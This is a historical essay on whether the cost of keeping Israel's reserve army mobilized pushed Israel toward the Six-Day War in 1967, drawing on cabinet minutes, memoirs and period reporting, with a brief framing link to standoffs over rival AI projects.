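# The cost of keeping Israel's reserves mobilized as pressure toward war in 1967, and what it suggests about AI standoffs

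## Israel's reserve army and the crisis of May 1967

The waiting period (*hamtana* in Hebrew) was the three weeks between Egypt's move into the Sinai peninsula on 15 May 1967 and Israel's attack on Egypt on 5 June, which opened the Six-Day War. For most of that time Israel kept the bulk of its reserve army mobilized. The reservists were civilians with jobs, so a large part of the workforce was missing from farms, factories and offices each day.

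Historians and journalists have often treated that drain as a reason for the war. On this view, Israel attacked because it could neither demobilize in front of the Egyptian army nor afford to stay mobilized. A state's holding cost is what it pays for each further day it stays ready to fight. If a high holding cost pushes a state toward striking first, that applies to any government that pays by the day to keep a strike ready, including one that wants to be able to stop a rival's AI project. But the argument depends on how Israel had built its army, and on what Israeli and Egyptian leaders thought they had learned from a very similar scare seven years earlier.

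### A small army with a large reserve

At full strength in 1967 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) numbered roughly 250,000. Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, a study of whether the Israeli attack deserves that name, gives 264,000 and also cites a declassified CIA estimate of 280,000. Almost three-quarters of these soldiers were reservists, which makes something like 190,000 to 200,000 people with civilian lives to leave. Most of the rest were conscripts doing their compulsory service, under a fairly thin layer of career officers and specialists. (A RAND Corporation study by Ben-Horin and Posen (1981), *Israel's Strategic Doctrine*, puts reservists at two-thirds of wartime strength, but by then the 1973 war had persuaded Israel that it needed a larger standing army.)

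Switzerland's system inspired Israel's reserve army, according to Ben Porat et al. in *Israel since 1980*. After finishing his conscript service, a man joined the reserve and had to serve several weeks a year to keep up his skills. The standing army therefore had to train future reservists and, in an emergency, hold off the enemy until the reserves arrived.

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, settled on this design soon after the war of 1948. In June 1949 he told a class of trainee infantry officers that Israel needed a regular army on alert and a trained reserve made up of every citizen. He conceded that military training placed a heavy burden on civilians, according to JTA's report *Israeli Army Must Be Prepared to Meet Possible Arab Attacks* (1949). That October he sent the chief of staff a document, which Israel's Defense Ministry archives summarize in *The IDF's organization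 and roles*. In it he asked for the whole nation to be ready for war and for the economy to carry on undisturbed, two aims that are in tension.

Israel's neighbors had far more people and could keep large standing armies. To match them in peacetime, Israel would have had to take a big share of its young men out of civilian work permanently. A reserve army let it use the same labor force in the economy on ordinary days and in the army in wartime, as Even and Yashiv explain in *היבטים כלכליים של מערך המילואים בצה"ל*, a Hebrew study of the economics of the reserves. Brower (2018) credits conscription and reserve duty with giving a small country outsized military power for very little money each year. The state spent so little partly because others bore some of the cost. Before 1967, employers or the reservists themselves mostly absorbed the lost wages, as Levy (2017) notes in *The Decline of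 the Reservist Army*, so the defense budget showed only part of what a call-up cost the country.

The arrangement works well only if emergencies are brief. Israeli doctrine, in Even and Yashiv's account, had three parts: deterrence, early warning and decisive victory. Early warning gives the army time to call reservists away from their jobs before fighting starts. A quick victory lets it send them back so the economy can recover. The doctrine doesn't provide for a long period of full mobilization without war.

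Israel also had strategic reasons for haste. Before 1967 it was only 12 kilometers wide at some points, and all but one of its air bases lay within range of Arab artillery, so its army could not give up land to gain time. According to The Washington Institute, Ben-Gurion's answer was to move any war onto enemy territory at once and keep it very short. Ben-Horin and Posen add that a long war of attrition would favor the side with more people and money, and that Israeli planners expected the superpowers to halt any war that Israel was clearly winning.

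So Israel had several reasons to want its wars short, but it does not follow that it needed to fight them early. Sending the reservists home without a fight (standing down) is as good for the economy as a quick victory, and much better than an expensive one.

### The Rotem alert of 1960

Israel had done that in 1960. After an Israeli raid on Syrian positions near the Sea of Galilee, false reports, probably from the Soviet Union, convinced the United Arab Republic (the short-lived union of Egypt and Syria) that Israel was about to attack Syria in force. Its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent the Egyptian army into Sinai, quietly and under radio silence. The first detachments crossed the Suez Canal on 17 February. Israeli intelligence had heard about the order, but the air force did not photograph the full deployment until a week later. About 500 Egyptian tanks and tank destroyers then stood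 opposite 20 to 30 Israeli tanks. Yitzhak Rabin, the IDF's chief of operations, wrote to the commander of the air force, "We've been caught with our pants down."

The General Staff issued emergency orders under the codename Rotem and asked for a mass mobilization of the reserves. Ben-Gurion refused and authorized a call-up of only 7,000 men, the fewest that would let the army stay on heightened alert for a long time. The IDF sent mostly regular units south. Military censors kept the alert out of the newspapers because Ben-Gurion wanted to avoid anything that Egypt might read as a provocation. Meanwhile, Israeli diplomats appealed to Washington and the United Nations. Israel already faced the problem it would face again in 1967. If the Egyptian army stayed where it was, Israel would have to keep reservists on the border indefinitely, at a steady cost to the country.

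On 27 February the Egyptian air force went back to routine exercises. Israeli intelligence took this as a sign of a lower alert, and Israel soon began releasing troops. By 5 March all but 400 of the reservists had gone home, although the Egyptian force was still fully deployed. The first Egyptian division began to leave on 9 March.

The two governments drew different lessons. Israeli leaders concluded that they could not accept another Egyptian build-up on that border and that they needed much earlier warning of one. They also believed that the episode had set tighter rules for what Egypt could do in Sinai. Egyptian leaders, whose press celebrated a brilliant victory, believed that they had gained room to maneuver because they could deter Israel by moving troops into Sinai without having to fight. When Egyptian troops crossed the canal again in May 1967, many on the Israeli General Staff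 at first took it for a second Rotem.

Rotem is a difficult precedent for the argument that the cost of waiting drives states to war. Israel waited at little cost and sent its reservists home before the Egyptians had left. It could do so because, unlike in 1967, it had called up only 7,000 men rather than a whole army, and Nasser had moved discreetly enough to withdraw without publicly backing down.

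### From Sinai to the attack

The crisis of 1967 also began with a false Soviet report, this time of Israeli troops massing near the Syrian border. The dates below come from three sources that sometimes differ by a day: Siman-Tov and Even's study of Israeli intelligence before the war (2018, in *The Six Day War*), Kurtulus, and the U.S. State Department's history of the crisis.

- 14–15 May: Egyptian troops move into Sinai in full public view, and Washington learns that Nasser has put his forces on alert.
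- 16–19 May: Egypt demands the removal of the UN Emergency Force, which had stood between the two armies since 1957, and the UN agrees. Israel orders a partial call-up on 16 May and a total one on 19 May.
- 22–23 May: Nasser closes the Straits of Tiran, the sea route to Israel's southern port, to Israeli ships. Under American pressure the Israeli cabinet postpones a military response and sends Foreign Minister Abba Eban abroad to look for support.
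- 25–26 May: Eban visits Washington, where President Lyndon Johnson warns him that Israel should not be the one to start a war.
- 28 May: The cabinet agrees to put off military action again and give diplomacy more time.
- 30 May: King Hussein of Jordan signs a defense pact with Nasser in Cairo.
- 1 June: Prime Minister Levi Eshkol brings opposition parties into a national unity government and hands the defense ministry to Moshe Dayan, a former chief of staff.
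- 4–5 June: The cabinet votes by a majority for war, and the air force attacks the next morning, destroying most of Egypt's warplanes on the ground.

Kurtulus divides these weeks at the cabinet decision of 23 May. He argues that the crisis was acute until then but eased afterwards, with the build-up in Sinai practically stopped and Egypt's strongest armored division in defensive positions well back from the border. Dayan, however, told the cabinet on 4 June that Egypt was preparing for an immediate attack. The disagreement matters here because the cost of keeping reservists mobilized could explain more of Israel's decision to strike if the crisis had eased. An imminent Egyptian attack would have been a separate reason to strike.

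### Why waiting cost the two sides different amounts

Egypt met the crisis mostly with soldiers already in uniform. Its army had an official strength of about 210,000, of whom some 50,000 were away fighting in Yemen's civil war. Kurtulus cites some sources that put the force in Sinai at 80,000 to 90,000 and declassified American documents that put it at 50,000, while other counts go as high as 100,000. Keeping these men in the desert cost money, but it closed few workshops in a country of some thirty million people. The historian Michael Oren, quoted by Kurtulus, describes Egyptian life as returning to normal by the end of May. The authorities had eased emergency regulations, and even tourism seemed to be picking up.

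Israel had a Jewish population of about two and a half million, so full mobilization put roughly one in ten people in uniform. The share of the workforce was much higher, because the burden fell on men of working age. Ben-Horin and Posen write that an emergency strains the Israeli economy to its limit because it takes away most of the country's able-bodied civilian men.

Yeshayahu Gavish, who led the IDF's Southern Command, thought the Egyptian deployment at the end of May was consistent with three plans. Egypt might attack and cut off the Negev desert in Israel's south, wait for an Israeli attack and stop it at prepared lines in Sinai, or stay where it was and exhaust Israel without a war. The third plan would have exploited the asymmetry by forcing Israel to keep its reserves mobilized. Siman-Tov and Even take the list from a memoir that Gavish published in 2016, so it is better evidence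 that the idea makes military sense than that it worried anyone in the last days of May.

Israel's difficulty was military as well as financial. If the government had sent most of the reservists home to save money, as it had in 1960, a large Egyptian force would have remained within reach of a border held only by a small regular army. Standing armies can attack quickly, and Ben-Horin and Posen point out that an attacker could hope to disrupt the mobilization of the reserves before it was complete. A country that relies on reserves therefore finds it expensive to stay mobilized but risks attack if it demobilizes. That risk would have existed even if the call-up had cost nothing, and accounts that blame the war on a strained economy tend not to separate it from the expense.

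### Three versions of the claim

Keeping reserves mobilized reduces economic output and carries a political risk, because the people called up may lose patience. Levy traces Israeli leaders' awareness of that risk to these three weeks, when mobilized reservists grew restless at the government's hesitation. Kurtulus is more doubtful that public opinion mattered. Writing while the cabinet's minutes were still classified, he found no evidence that it affected the decision to open fire, although he allows that public alarm may have strengthened the ministers who wanted to.

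The claim that the cost of waiting pushed Israel to war can mean several things, whichever part of that cost is meant, and evidence for one meaning may not support the others.

The strongest version of the claim is that the cost of keeping the reserves mobilized caused the war. Popular accounts describe an economy facing collapse and a government that had to attack or give in. If they are right, an Israel with a larger standing army, facing the same Egyptian divisions and the same closed straits, would have kept waiting or accepted a settlement. To believe this, one would want evidence that ministers who had opposed war changed their minds because of the cost, and some sign that they had no cheaper way to stay ready.

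A more limited claim is that the cost of mobilization determined only when Israel attacked. On this view, Israel would have fought anyway, over the straits or over the Egyptian army in Sinai, but it attacked in early June rather than July because it could not keep its reservists in the field all summer. Testing this claim would require knowing whether anyone in authority said how many more weeks the country could stay mobilized, and whether the decision to attack was based on that estimate.

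The cost of keeping the reserves mobilized may instead have been only one argument among several, in which case Israel might have made the same decision on the same day without it. The Jerusalem Post's account of the generals' anger at the government's delay fits this reading, listing an economy "virtually paralyzed by mobilization" alongside growing Arab armies, fading deterrence and the fear that the Arab air forces would strike first.

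## Three weeks of call-up: who was taken, what stopped and how the public reacted

The waiting period lasted three weeks, but most of Israel's reservists were away from work for only about two. The army called them up in stages, and sources differ on when, or whether, it reached full strength. The cost of keeping reservists mobilized builds up daily, so the total depends on how many were called up and when.

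### From 5,000 men to most of the reserve

Levi Eshkol learned of the Egyptian advance on 14 May, at an Independence Day show in a Jerusalem stadium. Yitzhak Rabin, the IDF's chief of staff, wanted to mobilize all the reserves at once, but Eshkol preferred to put only the regular army on alert, according to Oren's *Levi Eshkol, Forgotten Hero* (2003).

The first reservists left home on 16 May. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Prepares*, part of an online exhibition by the ministry's archives, gives their number as 5,000, while Oren gives 18,000. The next day Egyptian fighters flew over the nuclear reactor at Dimona, and Eshkol enlarged the call-up. Oren says he doubled it, which would make about 36,000 men. The ministry counts another 40,000 over the following days, or 45,000 in all. These totals are fairly close, so the sources disagree mostly about how fast reservists were called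 up in the first few days.

Sources disagree on the date of full mobilization. Ahron Bregman writes in *Israel's Wars, 1947–93* that the army moved to a full call-up on 19 May and completed it by the 20th. The Israel Ministry of Defense dates it to 23 May, the day Eshkol learned that Nasser had closed the Straits of Tiran. The earlier order may have covered most of the combat units and the later one the rest, but this is a guess.

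The call-up may still have been incomplete when the fighting began. *Middle East*, Time magazine's report on the June 1967 war, states that only three-fourths of the reserves had been mobilized by then. On the morning of 5 June, the radio broadcast the code names of the remaining units, including Close Shave and Alternating Current, and men hurried into the streets half in uniform to find their buses. The army had first tested this open method of summoning reservists in 1950, along with a "silent" one in which officers telephoned their men.

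These figures suggest that the wait took roughly two million to a little over three million days of civilian time, given a reserve of 190,000 to 200,000. The low estimate assumes that the ministry's date and Time's fraction are both right, so about 145,000 reservists served for 13 days before the war. The high estimate assumes that Bregman's date is right and everyone came, so nearly 200,000 served for 16 days. Both estimates also include the smaller numbers who served in the first few days.

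Reservists normally served several weeks a year, so two weeks in uniform was not unusual for any one man. In May 1967, though, nearly all of them went at the same time, and nobody could tell them when they would go home.

### What left with the men

The army took vehicles as well as people. Time lists laundry trucks, ice-cream trucks, taxis and private cars among the vehicles that carried reservists to their units. The military also requisitioned many civilian buses, stranding commuters, as the Israeli think tank ICGS (2024) notes in comparing 1967 with a later period of waiting.

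The call-up disrupted transport and work within days. JTA's *Israel Sets Up Special Emergency Bodies in Major Cities to Control Services*, a news report from about 25 May, describes city officials asking private car owners to help with transport because the call-up had caused a shortage of vehicles. Tel Aviv and other cities had far fewer buses, with some routes stopped and others running to a new timetable. One proposal was for women to replace mobilized drivers in essential services, and in many factories women were already doing the jobs of men who had left.

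Schoolchildren delivered the mail, and university students paid their own fares to remote kibbutzim (collective farms) to stand in for teachers, according to Time's *Israel*, published shortly before the war. Israel had planned for some of this. When it designed its reserve system after 1948, its planners expected women, the young and the old to move into factories, offices, hospitals and schools so that mobilization would not wreck the economy, as Bregman explains.

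Later writers tend to describe a nearly complete stop. Uri Avnery, a magazine editor who sat in Israel's parliament, the Knesset, wrote that once the reserves are called up the economy "grinds to a halt" and the men disappear from the streets, offices and coffee shops. Bregman writes that the country came "almost to a standstill". News reports from the time describe a less drastic disruption, with substitute staff running reduced services. These reports may be too cheerful, because the Israeli press was working closely with military censors and trying to project strength. The services that kept running also did not necessarily keep their quality. A student can take over a class for two weeks, but a toolmaker is harder to replace. Measuring the lost output requires the Bank of Israel's accounts. The evidence from daily life suggests that Israel had found ways to carry on for a while with most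 of its younger men gone, though with some inconvenience and probably a greater loss of production.

Food was not a pressing constraint. When shoppers began stocking up, the Ministry of Commerce and Industry said the country had ample fats, flour and sugar. In Jerusalem, which had been besieged in 1948, the authorities had stored enough staples for six months, according to Moment's *The Week Before the Six-Day War* (2017), an excerpt from a book by the American reporter Abraham Rabinovich.

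Some of the losses had little to do with the call-up. Tourists began leaving in mid-May, and Rabinovich learned that occupancy at the King David Hotel in Jerusalem had fallen overnight from 86 percent to one percent. Ynet's *With Iran in the crosshairs, Israel waits in calm* (2026) recalls that thousands of Israelis also left the country, and that the port of Eilat largely emptied because people thought Egypt might attack it. Guests would have stayed away from the King David even if Israel had met the crisis entirely with professional soldiers, and sending the reservists home would not have brought the guests back while the Egyptian army remained in Sinai. The crisis therefore cost Israel more than the mobilization alone did, and releasing the reservists could have reduced only the cost of the mobilization.

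### Reservists released and soldiers on the beach

The army released some reservists before the war because the long mobilization was a heavy burden on the country, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *The Waiting Period*, another page of the archives' exhibition. The page gives no number or date, but it mentions the release after describing the 28 May decision to keep waiting, which suggests late May or early June.

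That is a serious gap, because the release bears directly on the claim that Israel could not afford to wait. If the army could send men home to relieve the economy while the Egyptian divisions were still in Sinai, the government had a third option besides attacking and standing down, which was to keep waiting at a lower cost. The saving might have been large relative to the number released if the army chose the workers the economy needed most and kept those who had no job to return to, but whether it did so is unknown.

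Time's figure of a quarter of the reserve, or nearly 50,000 people, gives a possible upper limit on the number released. The army may have called up and then released some of those at home on 5 June, but they may equally have belonged to units it had never summoned. The release was a gesture if it covered only a few hundred soldiers, but if it covered tens of thousands, the cost of keeping the reserves mobilized in early June was well below its peak. Either way, somebody in authority thought the burden heavy enough to justify releasing soldiers in the middle of a crisis, and the front safe enough to spare them.

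A second group of soldiers left their units as part of a deception. On Saturday 3 June Moshe Dayan, the new defense minister, told a press conference that he would spend the weekend playing golf, and Rabin announced that he was going sailing. The IDF gave several thousand soldiers weekend leave and ordered them to gather on beaches and in parks, where reporters and Arab agents would notice them. The Jewish Chronicle's *The scams that hit the Arab war plans* draws these details from a secret report on Israeli deception by Britain's Ministry of Defence.

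An American diplomat then serving in Tel Aviv recalled the same weekend in an interview published by ADST, an oral-history archive of US diplomacy. He said the well-publicized leave had lulled people into thinking tensions were easing, but he saw troops as he drove home at about ten on Sunday night.

By then Israel's leaders had fixed the date for war. Rabinovich, who interviewed close to 300 soldiers and civilians after the fighting, dates the decision to Friday 2 June, although the cabinet did not vote until Sunday. We therefore can't infer from the weekend leave whether Israel could have reduced its costs and kept waiting. The leave involved a few percent of the army for two days, and the men were due back for the attack. Counting them as demobilized would make Israel look more able to wait than it was.

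Still, soldiers on a beach were a convincing sign of calm partly because outsiders knew that Israel had good reason to want its reservists back at work.

### Fear of an Arab attack

Public alarm rose sharply when Egypt closed the straits. Israeli leaders had warned for years that a closure would mean war, so the public now expected one. On 26 May Nasser declared that in a general battle Egypt's basic objective would be to destroy Israel. Jordan's pact with Egypt four days later seemed to complete Israel's encirclement. Two Israeli soldiers also died in a clash near the Syrian border, and Palestinian troops in Gaza fired mortars at Israeli positions for 40 minutes without hitting anything.

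Many Israelis thought of the Holocaust. Uzi Narkiss, the general who would soon lead the troops that took East Jerusalem, recalled people saying that they were surrounded and that nobody would help them. Bregman repeats a report that survivors of the Nazi camps were rushing to pharmacies for poison in case the Arab armies broke through.

The authorities were preparing for very large numbers of dead. Yehuda Avner, then a junior member of Eshkol's staff, came across members of a burial society measuring a Tel Aviv park and chanting a prayer of consecration. The hearse driver told him they were getting ready for 40,000 or 50,000 dead. This figure was a guess, and Avner told him to stop spreading rumors. Bregman gives an official estimate of 10,000. Other accounts mention burial sites in Jerusalem's parks, in Tel Aviv's Yarkon Park and at the stadium in Ramat Gan.

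People reacted mostly by helping to prepare for war, and Rabinovich thought that their fear "energized rather than paralyzed" them. Jerusalem's municipal trucks dumped sand at street corners, and grocers handed out sacks to fill with it. When residents phoned the city engineer about a home shelter, an official came within hours with the plan of their building. Schools held daily air-raid drills. Students at religious seminaries dug trenches on the Sabbath after rabbis ruled that the work was a matter of life and death. People stood in long lines to give blood. Jerusalem Cinematheque's *Israeli Public Signs Up to Help Towards Six-Day War* (1967), a newsreel from those weeks, shows Druze citizens who were exempt from service demonstrating in Tel Aviv for the right to be recruited.

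Time went further and claimed that the crisis had lifted the national mood. Israel had been in a recession, with high emigration and low morale, but now "the dream was very much alive again". Avner also remembered the recession and low morale, but he said the crisis made them worse. Both accounts could be true of different people, or of the same person at different times.

Later comparisons with 1967 need care because they use it to make a point about their own time. ICGS, writing about a bitterly divided Israel in 2024, describes the 1967 public as united and largely trusting of its leaders, while Ynet, admiring the calm of Israelis in 2026, describes panic and dread in 1967. Reports from May and June 1967 partly support both accounts.

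Almost all of this fear came from what Egypt had done and what Israelis thought would happen if they lost, rather than from the call-up. The call-up must have made it worse for families who were digging shelters without their men, and streets full of reservists were a daily reminder of the danger. But a country with a large professional army would have had much the same reasons to be afraid. The fear did put pressure on the government to act, but it would be a mistake to count that pressure as part of the cost of mobilization.

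### The radio address and the campaign for Dayan

On the evening of Sunday 28 May Eshkol went on the radio to explain that Israel would keep trying diplomacy. He had meant to record the speech in his office, but the day was so crowded that he had to go to the studio and read it live. According to Avner, he was hoarse with a cold and the pages were so full of corrections that he kept losing his place. At one point he signaled through the glass that he wanted to cut the broadcast short, and his aides signaled back that he had to finish. ICGS adds that cataracts made it hard for him to read the handwriting. (Avner, writing 41 years later, seems to have run two days together, since he puts the speech on the day that Abba Eban met President Johnson in Washington. His account is better evidence for what went wrong than for the date.)

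Listeners heard a prime minister who sounded lost. Bregman blames the delivery and finds little wrong with the text, which may be too generous. Oren writes that Israelis were also shocked to learn that their security would depend on a foreign power. He quotes the Haaretz columnist Ze'ev Schiff, who was amazed that a people who had been through the Holocaust would take such a risk again.

The next morning Haaretz declared that the government in its current form "cannot lead the nation in its time of danger". A cartoon in the daily Ma'ariv showed Nasser driving a tank over Eshkol as he lay in bed. Even Citizens for Eshkol, a group formed to support him in the 1965 election, called for a national unity government that would include Dayan and David Ben-Gurion. But the editor of Yedioth Ahronoth praised "the fighting people's government" and promised that there would be no Treblinka in Israel.

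People were already demanding new leaders before the speech. On Saturday 27 May, mothers and wives of mobilized soldiers stood outside the Prime Minister's Office and called for Dayan to become defense minister. Of the public protests in these weeks, this one had the most direct link to the call-up, because the women were there over sons and husbands the army had taken. They wanted someone they trusted to be in charge of the men's lives, and Oren does not report them asking for the men to come home or complaining about lost wages.

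The timing also counts against simple fatigue as an explanation. When the women demonstrated, most of the reservists had been in uniform for four to seven days, depending on which date for full mobilization is right. That was no longer than an ordinary spell of reserve duty. A week is long enough for people to become frightened or lose faith in a prime minister, but they are less likely to have been worn out by a mobilization that short.

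Some people wanted Dayan because he would fight, while others wanted a more reassuring defense minister whatever the government decided. Haim Moshe Shapira, the interior minister, pressed Eshkol to bring in the opposition even though he opposed an attack. "You want Dayan and you don't want war?" Eshkol asked him. When Eshkol finally gave Dayan the defense ministry on 1 June, many Israelis assumed that the order to attack would follow. Bregman writes that it seemed as if someone had released a brake, and adds in passing that the army could not stay mobilized indefinitely without wrecking the economy. He hardly mentions the economy elsewhere in his account of the public mood, which is about fear of the Arab armies and doubts about Eshkol.

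### Waiting in the Negev

The soldiers showed the clearest signs of tiring of the wait. Avnery describes the army massed in the Negev desert as increasingly impatient and irritable. He writes that time was "very short for the Israelis" and argues that a country can't keep an army of citizens waiting for long without serious psychological and economic risks.

The best-known story about their morale comes from the night of the radio address. In Oren's version, men listening on transistor radios in the desert reportedly began to cry, and in Avner's they smashed the radios and sobbed. Both accounts are secondhand. The story may well be true of some soldiers, but we can't infer from it how a force of well over 100,000 felt, and it is more about a bad speech and another postponement than the number of days away from home.

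Impatient reservists push a government toward war only if they want the order to attack, not if they want to go home. Avnery describes the soldiers as waiting for the order. Rabinovich describes a paratroop brigade in an orange grove beside Tel Nof air base on the morning of 5 June. One of its officers, who had no duties, had got up before dawn to look toward the runway for signs of activity. When the planes took off, the men watched in silence and then went to write postcards. "We hope it's finished soon," one of them wrote.

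Impatient civilians often had a different reason. On about 25 May JTA reported that time seemed all-important to most Israelis, who worried that Washington's plans for reopening the straits might take weeks or months. JTA was told that Israel would not wait that long unless ships could sail to Eilat in the meantime. That condition concerned the blockade, and JTA did not link it to the men missing from the factories, whom it had described a few paragraphs earlier.

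The delay helped the army in one way. Many of the reservists had come straight from civilian jobs, and ICGS credits Eshkol's refusal to be hurried with giving their units time to train and finish preparing. An attack on 23 May would have had to include some men who, by the ministry's dates, received their call-up that day.

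## What ministers, generals and Washington said about the cost of waiting

Israel's cabinet decided when the waiting period would end. Each minister, including the prime minister, had one vote, and the generals who attended its meetings could argue but not vote. If the cost of the call-up changed any minister's mind, the minutes should show it, although people don't always mention a cost that everyone in the room already knows. Yaacov Lozowick, who ran Israel's State Archives, writes in Tablet that the minutes of the ministers' security meetings from January to July 1967 fill 935 pages.

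### 23 May: a delay of two days

The cabinet met on 23 May, just after Nasser had closed the Straits of Tiran. Rabin proposed destroying Egypt's air force on the ground and then sending armor into Gaza and western Sinai, which Israel could later hand back in return for open straits. According to Oren, in *Did Israel Want the Six Day War?*, Rabin warned that Egypt would dig in further the longer Israel waited, and that attacking an entrenched army might cause as many as fifty thousand casualties. He also thought Israel would lose its power to deter.

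Rabin was describing a closing window, in which a state expects a strike to work less well later than now. He could have made the same speech even if keeping reservists in the desert had cost Israel nothing.

Most ministers still preferred diplomacy. Haim Moshe Shapira, the interior minister, pointed out that Israel would be fighting without a firm American commitment, and that an air strike on Egypt would leave the north open to the Syrians. "I'm willing to fight," he said, "but not to commit suicide." The cabinet gave President Johnson the 48 hours he had asked for. Ezer Weizman, the IDF's head of operations, made the decision easier by telling ministers that the air force could still achieve tactical surprise whenever they needed it.

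The American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, thought his warnings had helped. In his *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State* (1967), he reported his impression that an Israeli attack had been hours away and was now several days off, though he admitted this might be wishful thinking.

Nobody seems to have talked about the economy that day, which is not surprising, since many of the reservists had only just left work. In Washington on 24 May, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that a long war would hurt Israel's economy. If anything, expecting such a war would have given the government more reason to delay, though Wheeler's remark is sometimes mistaken for one about the cost of waiting.

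### 26–28 May: three more weeks

The economy first comes up on 26 May. Lozowick writes that the members of the security cabinet felt trapped. The Egyptians were reinforcing, Jordan was about to join them, and Israel had no realistic prospect of buying more weapons. Most of the reserves were in uniform, and the economy "could not afford them to stay mobilized for long." This is Lozowick's summary, so we can't tell who made the point or whether "long" meant two weeks or two months.

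Readiness used up machines as well as labor. Egyptian jets had just flown toward the Dimona reactor for the second time. In an extract from that day's discussion, the Israeli Ministerial Committee on Security Affairs' *Minutes of an Extended Meeting of the Ministerial Committee on Security Issues* (1967), Eshkol recounts asking his generals why they did not keep six aircraft circling over the reactor day and night. They told him that this would wear out the planes, and that they could accept only so much wear. The air force saved its planes by keeping them on the ground.

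Rabin had also limited the call-up of reservists. That afternoon he told the Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee (1967) that the army had called up most of its field units but had left several tens of thousands of people at home. One member, Meir Yaari, asked why, when Israel might face attack from three sides. "I believe we still have time," Rabin answered. Another member, Yosef Serlin, complained that he had expected a general call-up, and recalled hearing that the army could not take everyone out of the market. This is the only mention of the economy in the typed record, which stops at 6:45 p.m. because a religious member objected to writing on the Sabbath.

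Serlin's brief remark makes it more likely that many of the reservists still at home on 5 June had never been called up, rather than called up and then released. It also suggests that somebody was already weighing the call-up against the needs of the economy and had settled on less than full mobilization.

The rest of the committee's discussion was about Egypt. Aharon Yariv, the head of military intelligence, said that Nasser had time and could use it to build up his strength. Eshkol said that some good friends were advising Israel to do nothing, and that he feared this was dangerous. He said that acting would be harsh but that not acting might be harsher.

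The next morning, Barbour visited the Defense Ministry and found officials convinced that Egyptian planes might attack at any moment. In another cable, the US Embassy in Israel (1967) reported that the Israelis feared losing their airfields in a surprise strike and being unable to respond. Barbour argued that American intelligence saw no such attack coming, but he did not persuade them. He concluded that the government "cannot be convinced Nasser will not strike first", and he noted that the army was pressing Eshkol very hard. His cable does not mention missing workers or idle factories, although Israeli officials who wanted Washington to hurry would have had good reason to bring them up.

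Foreign Minister Abba Eban got back from Washington that night, and the cabinet argued almost until dawn. In Jack May's account, written as if it were live news for BICOM, a British pro-Israel group, Rabin urged ministers to strike at once because the Egyptian army would be harder to attack in three weeks. Eban wanted to give the Americans those three weeks to assemble an international convoy to sail through the straits. During the debate on 28 May, a message arrived from Johnson, warning of possible Soviet intervention and asking Israel not to strike first. The message swung the debate in favor of waiting, and Eshkol accepted a three-week delay, though he doubted that the convoy would work.

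Oren writes that the army put the cost of inaction at $20 million a day. He doesn't give a source for the figure or explain what it included. At that rate, three weeks would have cost about $420 million.

The cabinet's decision of 28 May is hard to reconcile with the view that the economy forced Israel to go to war. The ministers knew that waiting was expensive, having discussed two days earlier how hard it would be for the country to afford a long mobilization, but they still agreed to a delay that would have run until about 18 June. Perhaps they didn't believe the more alarming estimates, or perhaps they did and thought that American support was worth the money.

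When Eshkol met the generals that week, they were furious, but they too were mostly worried about harms other than the cost of keeping the reserves mobilized. Ariel Sharon told him that Israel had destroyed its most powerful weapon, the enemy's fear. He said it would have to "pay a far higher price in the future," meaning lives, for something it had to do anyway.

### 2 June: the quartermaster's warning

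On the morning of Friday 2 June the ministers went to army headquarters to hear from the whole General Staff. Ami Gluska, a historian of the army's part in the crisis, describes a sharp clash that instantly spoiled the mood of the evening before, when the ministers had toasted the new unity government. Salim Salameh's Arabic translation of the minutes (2017) gives the argument speech by speech.

Yariv began by reading out an estimate of what two or three more weeks of waiting would do. Military intelligence had prepared it after the decision of 28 May, so it was the closest thing the ministers had to an official assessment of the harm from delay. It covered military and political effects but not the effect on the Israeli economy. It predicted that Egypt would lay mines, build fortifications and bring troops back from Yemen, and that each extra day would greatly reduce Israel's chance of winning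 control of the air. Arab governments would lose their respect for Israel. The United States might find itself isolated in the region and become less willing to break the blockade or to help Israel in a war.

The generals who spoke after him gave more detail. Yeshayahu Gavish, who commanded the southern front, said that two Egyptian divisions had been in the area when Nasser closed the straits and that there were now six. Another 32,000 mines had reached the Gaza Strip and only needed to be laid. Motti Hod, the commander of the air force, said that his pilots could do the job later if they had to, but with more effort and heavier losses. Yariv described confusion on the Egyptian side, where some soldiers had gone 48 hours without food or water and others had arrived in their own robes because there were no uniforms. But the Egyptians were becoming better organized. Of 44 tanks in the Gaza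 Strip, 19 had been out of order, and the latest report put the number at ten.

Shapira wasn't convinced. If Egypt already had almost its whole army dug in, he asked, what difference would another week or ten days make? Moshe Dayan, in his first full day as defense minister, gave him three answers:

- Fortifications get stronger over months, not days, and Israeli raids on such positions had cost forty or fifty dead just to take the first post.
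- Foreign governments might stop the war after three to five days, so a day or two lost at the border could turn a victory into a failure.
- Israel also had to reach Sharm el-Sheikh, at the mouth of the straits, and might run out of time to get there.

Nobody had mentioned the cost of the mobilization until Matti Peled, the army's quartermaster general, asked the ministers what they were waiting for. (Newspaper accounts sometimes attribute his speech to another officer, Moshe Peled.) He had seen a report of a meeting in the deputy defense minister's office, and he said the economy could no longer hold out and food was barely reaching the places that needed it. He said the soldiers' morale was excellent but asked how long it would stay that way once they learned that everything they had left behind was falling apart. He met regularly with the heads of the civilian ministries and doubted that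 the cabinet knew what they knew. "The State of Israel does not have endless endurance," he said, according to the English version in the journalist Mitch Ginsburg's *Revealed, the war before the Six Day War*.

This is the clearest statement of the economic argument at any of the decision meetings, and it came from someone in a position to know about supplies. But there are reasons to discount it somewhat. Peled wanted the war to start, and he had just told the ministers that their questions showed a lack of faith in the army. "Collapse" doesn't fit well with the reduced but working services and ample staple foods reported that May. Tzvi Dinstein, the deputy defense minister whose office had held the meeting, was in the room and seems to have said nothing to support him. Peled also conceded that the army would still win in three weeks' time, but he was worried about the home front.

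His point about the soldiers was a forecast. Avraham Yoffe and Sharon, the two reserve commanders who had spent two weeks with their men in the Negev, did not report that anyone wanted to go home. Yoffe said the feeling there was that Israel was showing no initiative, and Sharon said the army's fighting spirit was very high.

Eshkol dismissed the argument. He told Peled he doubted that a general knew more than the government about what the country had in reserve. He thought Israel's civilian supplies were no worse than they had been ten years earlier.

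Dayan then defended Peled, saying that the burden on the economy was really a burden on manpower. Israel had also called up many people in the 1956 war, but it began releasing them after a week because the fighting was over. If the army had to stay mobilized for two or three weeks before a war, he said, there would not be enough people to carry the load.

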